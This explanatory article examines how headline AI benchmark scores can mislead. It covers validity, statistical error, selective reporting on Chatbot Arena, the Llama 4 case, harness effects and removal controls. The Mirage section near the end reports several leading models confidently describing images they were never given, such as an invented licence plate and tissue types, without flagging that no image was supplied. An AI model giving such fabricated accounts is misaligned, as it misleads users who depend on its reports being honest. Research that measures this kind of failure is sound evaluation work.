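# Benchmark theatre: what headline AI scores leave out, and how to test for missing capabilities

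## What does a benchmark score claim?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Researchers run many models on the same benchmark to compare them and track progress, and developers quote the results when they release a new model. The headline score is the single number a developer puts in its announcement. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues' review of about 110 critical studies, traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where surveyors used a groove in a fixed surface as a reference point for measuring heights.

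A benchmark score usually stands in for something nobody can measure as directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers care little about any particular mathematics benchmark but want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

"Benchmark theatre" is a commentators' term for presenting scores as proof of an ability when the scores would look much the same without it. SoftwareSeni's *What Is Benchmark Theater and Why Enterprises Keep Falling for It*, a vendor's explainer, derives it from "security theater", meaning measures that look rigorous and add no safety. It treats the practice as structural, since a whole industry tunes its systems to a few public tests and nobody needs to cheat. AI Accelerator Institute's *The benchmark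 gap explained* uses the phrase for "evaluation performed as spectacle". Researchers mostly use drier terms, though Eriksson and colleagues quote a description of benchmarks as a "technological spectacle" that helps companies market their products. The practical danger is a capability gap, a kind of task that a model fails although its overall scores suggest it would succeed. A low score can also suggest a gap that is not there.

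### How a score comes about

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, OpenAI's collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems. It is old and no longer hard, but its simplicity makes it a good example. People wrote the problems by hand. About 1,000 of them form the test, and the rest are for training. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. One problem gives the yield of three milkings (the third only as a difference from the first), the milk left over at the end of the day and the price per gallon, and asks for the farmer's revenue, which is $616.

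To turn such problems into a score, a tester needs a harness, which is the software around the model during the test. It includes prompts, tools, memory handling, and limits on time or on tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, because the models often made arithmetic mistakes, and had them write out a full solution before the final answer. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved 20.6% of the problems with written solutions, but only 5.2% when the researchers trained it to give the final answer directly.

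Changes that look like mere formatting can also affect how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its results with those of HELM, an older collection of benchmark results whose prompts, unlike the paper's, included a few worked examples. On four benchmarks where the model writes a free answer that must match a label exactly, the average rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.25 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On ten other benchmarks it was 0.74. Only three models appeared in both collections, so the coefficients are rough, but the researchers thought the gap large enough to drop the four benchmarks from their analysis.

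The grader then decides whether an answer passes. It can be an answer key, a unit test for computer code, a person, or another model. For GSM8K, the grader compares only the final number with the key. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, which makes them false passes. A grader can also reject a right answer, a false fail, for instance because the key is wrong. The researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain an error serious enough to break them. The score is the share of problems with a passing answer.

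### From a phenomenon to a claim

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide the path to a published result into four steps: a phenomenon, which is the abstract thing of interest; a task that makes it concrete; a metric that scores the task; and a claim about the phenomenon based on the score. With GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems briefly, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The claim might be "this model solves 80% of problems like these", which stays close to the task, or "this model can reason", which goes beyond it. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but they see a problem in extending claims from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

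Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that cannot be measured directly. A depression questionnaire, for example, records only a person's answers, so researchers have to show that those answers track the illness. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same applies to tests of language models' abilities.

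Content validity is the extent to which a benchmark's tasks represent all the important parts of the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without a calculator. The setters therefore choose numbers that are easy to handle, so a high score would not predict how well a model performs with large ones.

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores forecast performance outside the test. MedQA, a popular medical benchmark, pairs short descriptions of patients with multiple-choice questions about the diagnosis. To have predictive validity, its scores must forecast how accurately models diagnose real patients. Alaa and colleagues propose checking this by matching the descriptions to similar cases in hospital records. In small trials with clinical data, they found significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks.

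Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing agree. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept ranked the models similarly. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not. Correlations were frequently near zero or negative for benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, recognises unsafe content or avoids social bias. Two developers could therefore each report a good "refusal" score from tests that measure quite different things.

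Discriminant validity is the converse requirement that tests of different things should agree less. Capability benchmarks do badly on this, since Desai and colleagues found that a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark rank models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind do. They also examined BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, in which one item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Across the study's 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). If a developer's only evidence on bias is BBQ accuracy, it may mostly be reporting another measure of reasoning.

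Desai and colleagues do not take weak correlations among safety tests as proof that the tests are badly built, since "bias" or "safety" may be several things under one name. Their analysis also does not rule out a general ability that raises every score, which would make reasoning and knowledge tests agree even if each measured its own subject well. Correlations across many models are also weak evidence about any one model, because two abilities can rise together in 50 models and still differ in another.

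### How exact is the number?

Even a perfectly valid test has a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible ones. If p is the share of questions that the model gets right and n the number of questions, the standard error of the score, the typical size of the error from the luck of the draw, is

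√( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, to each side. So the result is compatible with a score between about 76.5% and 83.5% on the whole pool of questions. To halve the margin, the tester needs four times as many questions.

Comparisons between models are less certain than individual scores. If two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 5 points. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference falls to 3.5 points.

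Sometimes the simple formula gives too small a standard error. In reading tests, many questions are about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong. For DROP, one such test, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points where the simple formula gave 0.44. Scores also vary by chance because most models choose their words with some randomness. *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents a software library for such comparisons, warns that the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

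This arithmetic doesn't show whether a benchmark is valid. A wrong answer key, a leaked question or a task that doesn't capture the intended phenomenon shifts the score without widening the confidence interval, so a huge benchmark can measure the wrong thing very precisely.

### What an average conceals

Suppose that two models sit the same 500-question mathematics test. The numbers here are invented.

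| Kind of problem (100 of each) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number arithmetic | 80% | 98% |
| Percentages | 80% | 97% |
| Unit conversion | 80% | 96% |
| Rates and speeds | 80% | 94% |
| Problems with an irrelevant number in the text | 80% | 15% |
| **Average** | **80%** | **80%** |

Both models have a headline score of 80%, but Model B is the better choice for someone whose problems contain only relevant information, and nearly useless for someone who pastes in invoices full of figures that do not matter. Eriksson and colleagues report the complaint that benchmarks reveal little about how a model goes wrong. They quote an earlier review, which says that ranking models by one number is easy and actionable, but that knowing when and why they fail is much more important. The table shows when and why Model B fails only because somebody sorted the questions by kind. Without a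 category for irrelevant numbers, its failures would have looked like scattered mistakes.

Model A's 80% on percentages is also ambiguous. The model might always solve the same 80 of the 100 problems and never the other 20, or it might solve each problem four times out of five. Telling these apart requires repeated runs.

### Three things "cannot" may mean

People say that a model "cannot" do a task based on quite different findings. In the weakest sense, they mean that the model failed under the conditions of the test. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model solved 5.2% of GSM8K problems when it had to answer at once, but another version of it, trained to write out the steps, solved about four times as many. The low score was real, but it depended on both the model and the set-up.

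"Cannot" may also mean that the model is unreliable, succeeding on some attempts and not others. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model (a verifier) to pick the one most likely to be correct. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger, because the samples often included a correct solution. Bean and colleagues cite a similar case in which repeated trials showed that the models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to. Whether a 5% success rate counts as an ability depends on the use, since it is enough for someone who can make 100 attempts and recognise a success,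 but not for someone who needs an invoice to be correct the first time.

The strongest sense is that the model fails under every condition anyone tried. Showing this takes a search through prompts, tools, computing budgets and further training, known as elicitation, and the finding covers only the conditions tried. For example, Cobbe and colleagues used what they called a naive extrapolation from ordinary training on their problems to estimate that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the test, more than 50,000 times as many as their largest model had. The estimate applied only to that training method, and their own verifier already improved on it.

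A headline score by itself supports only the weakest of these readings, and only if the reader knows what the conditions were.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark makers handle all this by reviewing papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini cut those to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers by hand, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

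Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% define the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested because the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% make at least some use of constructed ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. At least some of the material in 27.0% was chosen because it was readily available, which fits badly with a formula that assumes a random draw. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so for most benchmarks a reader cannot tell from the paper whether the leading model is ahead by more than luck. Just over half (53.4%) offer some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should.

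Bean and colleagues draw eight recommendations from this and try them on GSM8K. One concerns contamination, where test questions or answers are in the model's training data or the model looks them up during the test.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Names both the reasoning and the arithmetic, but does not separate reading comprehension from logic |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Slips in arithmetic can lower the score; the calculator belongs to Cobbe and colleagues' set-up, not to the benchmark |
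| Build a representative set of tasks | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions to test for sensitivity to phrasing |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not arise, since the problems are new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret reserve of questions and no marker text for filtering the test out of training data; models do markedly worse on fresh problems of the same type |
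| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample, several runs, standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Not done; later researchers did it |
| Justify the construct validity | Compares itself with earlier problem sets, but does not say how word problems relate to reasoning at large |

GSM8K is one of the better cases by these standards, but it still has weak spots in at least half the rows. Bean and colleagues do not expect any benchmark to satisfy the whole list, but they ask benchmark makers to explain what they skipped.

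The review has limits. It stops at papers from 2024 and covers only peer-reviewed work at large conferences, so it misses tests that companies release without review, some of which may well produce headline scores. The automatic screening may have discarded relevant papers. Most papers had one primary reviewer, and in a sample of 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another team might well reach a figure some way from 47.8% for "contested" definitions, because that label is a judgement. The 16% figure for statistical tests is more reliable because it is much easier to establish whether a paper contains one.

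## How are the announced numbers chosen?

A developer announcing a model chooses which benchmarks to mention, which version of the model to test and which harness to test it in. Each choice can raise the published scores even if every result is real. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its main rival on 20 benchmarks, so that luck alone decides which scores higher on each. If the outcomes are independent, the new model has a 99.4% chance of leading on at least five. An announcement that lists only those five would show the new model ahead on every benchmark it mentions.

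If a model does badly on one benchmark, the developer can leave that benchmark out of the announcement, which will then read just like one for a model without the weakness.

### Which benchmarks reach the announcement

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, manually recorded every benchmark that 11 American, European and Chinese developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. The announcements for 112 of the releases included at least one benchmark, and there were 231 different benchmarks in total. The researchers then classified each benchmark by what its makers say it measures, and compared this with how the developers described it.

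Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appear in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appear in only one release. The most frequent, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics exam, appears in 46.8% of the releases analysed, and the tenth most frequent appears in 24.5%. Anyone comparing two models from their announcements therefore has few scores on the same benchmarks.

These figures don't prove that developers hide bad results. Some benchmarks suit only one kind of model, and the study had no data on tests that developers ran but didn't report. It found that none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, harm or safety, but developers usually put such results in model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, which the study excluded.

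Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench presents itself as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined for it describe it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have put it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". The same score can therefore support a claim about programming in one announcement and a much broader claim in another. The researchers' classification rests on one person's labels, which the other two reviewed, but the inconsistency is visible in the developers' own wording.

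A developer can also write the test. In the 2025 announcements, 36 benchmarks came at least partly from a developer that used them on its own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. One company may therefore choose the questions, the conditions and the results it publishes. Writing a benchmark isn't suspicious in itself, since many other researchers have used GSM8K, which also came from OpenAI.

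### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model i has a strength βᵢ and the probability that voters prefer model i to model j is

1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

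They then convert the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some developers tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before release and published the score of only one. The public records leave out private tests, so the researchers sampled 5,864 head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They found 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google.

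Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose that every version has a true score of 1,200 and that the luck of the votes gives each measured score a standard error of 10 points. On average, the best of N independent scores will be

1,200 + 10 × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. The noise level is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names and got 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 20 points either way, or roughly two standard errors. The last column of the table shows the effect with half as much noise, which takes about four times as many votes.

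| Equally good versions tested | m(N) | Average gain, standard error 10 | Average gain, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 points | 11.2 points |

The same thing happens with a fixed set of questions. Suppose ten equally good versions each have an expected score of 80% on 500 questions, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The best of the ten would gain 2.8 points on average if their scores varied independently. The gain is smaller in practice because the versions answer the same questions, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 1.9 points.

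The size of the effect on Chatbot Arena is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates from its simulation: about 100 points from ten versions in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's spread was arbitrary. Its own analysis gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which matches the table's figure for a standard error of 5.

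The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains much of the difference. The top-scoring version of a model may have been lucky, but voters may also really prefer it, and the note says that the simulation mixes these two effects. The second effect can be large. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a bigger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. LMArena considers this kind of selection a service because it believes a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

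The operators also pointed out, correctly, that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping margins of error, so they are no evidence of a real difference. This doesn't answer the complaint, because four other models ranked between the two entries, and a developer that could publish either score would have gained four places by luck.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they argue that only a few favoured developers knew they could test many versions. LMArena replies that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. But in the same reply, LMArena promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" this permission, which suggests that the earlier text did not make it clear.

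### The Llama 4 episode

Voters on the leaderboard may prefer qualities that readers of the score don't have in mind, as happened with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard, in launch text reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this version ranked second. It was tuned for conversation and was not the model that users could get.

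Willison (2025) also quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to appeal to human voters. The operators released more than 2,000 of its battles, and The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, found that the model's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The operators also tested the version that Meta had actually released, which came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

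The 1,417 that Meta announced was a real score, and Meta had labelled it "experimental", but a reader would have been wrong to expect the released model to do as well.

### How the set-up moves the score

After choosing a model and a benchmark, a developer still has choices that can affect the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, measured how much they matter. One of its tests used SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in real software and unit tests grade the result. Changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15. These are large effects, since at a score of 70%, chance in which questions are included accounts for about 4 points either way.

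Future AGI, a vendor of testing tools, describes an August 2026 study that kept the model fixed and changed how the harness shortened old tool results and reacted when the work stalled. On 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, run with a tight limit on the model's working text, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. This account is second-hand, and the tight limit probably made the harness matter more than usual.

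For simple question-and-answer tests, the set-up matters much less. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Popular software libraries run it with different prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). Epoch AI tried several combinations on one of OpenAI's open models and got average scores between 74% and 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports the range without mentioning that the differences were not significant. Epoch AI also found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores match those from independent runs, so there is little sign of manipulation on this test.

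The company that hosts an open model can make a larger difference. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, and others cut answers short. Epoch AI normally avoids counting failed requests as wrong answers but did so in this experiment, so part of the gap reflects unreliable service rather than worse answers. The interface can matter too. MiniMax, another developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, which tests how a model deals with a simulated customer.

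Computing resources are another source of error in tests where the model works inside a software environment. Anthropic describes how a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

An announcement can compare a new model in a carefully tuned harness (the software around the model) with an older model in a plain one. Much of the reported improvement may then come from the harness.

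### Remedies and their limits

An outside evaluator can run every model in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, does this for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. All models get the same command line and no special tools, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This makes comparisons fairer because developers don't choose the harness. It also removes some of the luck, because a lucky run is unlikely to be repeated. But if a developer picked the model version that happened to suit a public set of questions, that version will have the same advantage in the rerun.

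A common harness may also understate a model's abilities. Epoch AI therefore recommends using a standard harness to compare models and using the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle benchmark, published both kinds of result for GPT-6 Astra. Outside evaluators also make their own choices. Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses only 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so comparing scores from before and after that date needs care. Outside evaluators normally cannot test versions that a developer has discarded.

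To deal with discarded versions, Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Under LMArena's milder policy of September 2025, a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. If the final score relies on these new votes, the developer gains nothing from choosing a version that scored well by luck, because the new votes played no part in the choice. But they don't correct for a model tuned to please voters, and readers still don't learn how the other versions scored. Willison had made this last objection in 2025, arguing that the hidden scores would help show how well developers are doing.

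Arena's April 2026 policy still lets a developer test several versions privately, and Arena still gives those results only to the developer. The policy also has a rule that would have applied to a case like Llama 4. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two turn out to differ.

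Published transcripts let outsiders see how a model earned its score. They worked well for Llama 4 because anyone could read the battles and notice the emoticons. However, the operators released them only after people complained, and a sample of one version's answers doesn't show how the other 26 behaved. Publishing transcripts of a fixed test would also reveal its questions.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of a manual review of the benchmark, any grading requirements that the tasks don't mention, the checks for leaked questions, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, for example, gives a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE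 (Internal)", against 68.5% for the previous model, without results for competitors or details of how the company built and checked the test.

Partial disclosure seems to have achieved little so far. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew support from a benchmark the company had created, and an audit that July led OpenAI to retract its recommendation of the replacement. But Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings without labelling individual tasks, so outsiders cannot recalculate old scores using only the sound ones. The GPT-5.5 announcement still reported a SWE-Bench Pro score, with a footnote about evidence of memorisation. Ganhotra's audit trail would also miss the kind of selection that took place on Chatbot Arena unless it stated how many versions the developer had tried.

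Reporting standards could call for that number. NIST, the US standards agency, has guidance on benchmark evaluation, and Bean and colleagues make similar recommendations for people who build benchmarks. Such standards can make published scores easier to interpret and repeat, but they do less about the scores a developer leaves out unless they also require a list of every test the developer ran. Even then, developers could ignore NIST's guidance, because it is voluntary.

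Evaluators who work inside the company could in principle see the discarded versions and the unflattering benchmarks. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The essay is about the pace of AI development, not launch scores. How much readers of announcements would benefit depends on whether the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's approval.

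### Secret questions and outside checks

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret protects it from contamination, but it also stops outsiders from finding its mistakes. The questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, were public, so the research organisation FutureHouse could check them. Baack and colleagues cite its July 2025 review, which found that published research directly contradicts the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Even so, more than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in developers' 2025 announcements came after the review.

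When a test is private, readers have to trust whoever holds the questions. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a largely private set of advanced mathematics problems, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI secretly funded its development. Outsiders could not weigh this conflict of interest while the funding was secret, though the funding doesn't show that any FrontierMath score is wrong.

Keeping questions secret can also make the measurement worse. A developer's own interface usually gives the most faithful access to its model. But Epoch AI notes that these interfaces often offer weaker data security than outside hosts, so an evaluator with secret questions may prefer a host and risk cut-off answers and failed requests. As a compromise, an independent reviewer could inspect the whole private set and publish the error rate along with a few retired questions. Readers would then have to trust the reviewer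 instead of the developer, and could check only the retired questions.

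## Would a benchmark show that a capability was missing?

A benchmark can reveal a missing capability only if the score would be noticeably lower without it. Four common problems can keep the score up anyway. The benchmark may have no task that needs the ability, just as the AIME exam has no arithmetic with large, awkward numbers. It may have some such tasks, but too few to move the average. Its tasks may seem to need the ability when a shortcut that doesn't use it works just as well. Or the tasks may be so easy for current models that even a model without the ability gets nearly everything right.

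### Ten questions in 500

Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 500 questions need a particular ability. A model that lacks it loses at most 2 percentage points. That is smaller than the score's uncertainty, which is about 3.5 points either way for a score of 80%.

The real loss is usually smaller still, because the model will get some of the ten right by luck. If f is the share of questions that need the ability, a the model's accuracy on them if it had the ability, and g its accuracy on them without it, the score falls by

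f × (a − g)

With four answer options, guessing gives g = 25%. If a is 80%, the loss is 0.02 × 0.55, or 1.1 points. The loss would exceed 3.5 points only if at least 32 of the 500 questions required the ability.

A larger benchmark only partly solves this. With 5,000 questions, of which 100 need the ability, the margin of error shrinks to 1.1 points, so a 2-point loss exceeds it. But a reader who sees a score of 78% cannot tell that the model would have scored 80% with the ability.

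The ten questions are much more informative on their own than when averaged with the other 490. If the answers are free text, lucky guesses are rare, so a model without the capability would probably fail all ten. A model with an 80% success rate on such questions would fail all ten only about once in ten million tries.

### Running out of hard tasks

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models or shows their limits. A related problem affects the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. METR rates each task by the time a skilled person needs, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Only five of its 228 tasks are rated at 16 hours or longer, and METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

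Suppose a model solves all five tasks. If it succeeds on each independently with probability p, the chance of solving all five is p⁵. That is 5% when p is 55%, so a perfect result only makes it likely that the true success rate is above 55%. It also provides little evidence about much longer work, because a model that loses track of a project after a week could get the same results on this suite as one that can keep going for a month.

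### Taking the input away

A removal control is a direct test for shortcuts. The tester takes away an input that the task is supposed to need, runs the benchmark again and checks whether the score falls. For questions about pictures, this means leaving out the pictures. An ability such as planning is harder to remove, but the tester can sometimes run the benchmark on a different system known to lack the ability in question. For example, the tester could give a vision test to a language model that accepts only text.

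The method is about as old as the benchmarks for answering questions about images. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) trained one version of its model to ignore the images. That version answered 17.15% of the questions correctly, compared with 19.43% for the best version that used images. People who tried the questions without the images got 7.86% right. The model probably did better than people because it had learned from its training data which answers were common.

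In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) tried to prevent models from answering questions without using the image. They told question writers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" with questions that require the image. Many of the wrong options in the multiple-choice version came from people who had answered without seeing the image, so common sense alone would often lead to a wrong answer.

A stricter test pairs each question with two images that have different answers. *Yin and Yang* (2015) asked workers to change a clip-art scene so that the answer to a yes/no question flipped. A model that can't see the scene has to give the same answer to both versions. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out that such a model therefore scores zero if it gets credit only for answering both correctly. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) used pairs of similar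 images and found that one model, trained on the older unpaired data, gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%.

Researchers found the same problem in text. In natural language inference, a model reads a statement (the premise) and decides whether a second statement (the hypothesis) is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the first. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI, a popular dataset, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that gave clues to the label. For example, given a picture of a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a false statement by saying that she was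 not taking money for them. A classifier could use the word "not" as a clue without seeing the premise.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argued that a worthwhile test of inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. Its models, which saw only the hypothesis, did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

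Gururangan and colleagues also tested three stronger models on only the questions that the word-based classifier had got wrong. The best of them fell from 86.5% on all of SNLI to 72.7% on these harder questions. The clues that the classifier used had therefore inflated the model's score, but it could still answer most questions without them.

### The Mirage study

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied the removal control to leading commercial models. They first asked 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays, birds and licence plates, without supplying any images. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting one as a "mirage" if the model neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. On average, every model tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number BYR 3342. GPT-5 described kidney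 when asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, an instruction testers often use, raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in 14 models, with mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% on a much larger set of 19,004 samples.

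Asadi and colleagues then ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six well-known benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks are medical: VQA-RAD has questions about radiology images, MicroVQA about microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM about clinical images in general. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about videos. For each pair of model and benchmark, the researchers calculated a mirage score:

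mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. All four models date from 2025, so the figures may differ for later models.

A further experiment tested how well a model could learn to answer a benchmark's questions from their text alone. ReXVQA has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out test, it beat all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training is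 unlikely to have included the questions.

This is strong evidence about ReXVQA, because a model that cannot see images came first on a test of reading X-rays. It is weaker evidence about the other models. The small model had learned the benchmark's patterns from 100,000 examples, much as the hypothesis-only classifier had with SNLI. Its score shows that the text contains clues to the answers, but not that the other models relied on them.

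### Allowing for lucky guesses

The mirage score makes no allowance for chance. Suppose that a model gets 80% with images and 60% without them on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 60/80, or 75%. But a model that knew nothing would still get 25% by guessing, so the researcher should subtract this from both figures:

(60 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 35 ÷ 55 = 64%

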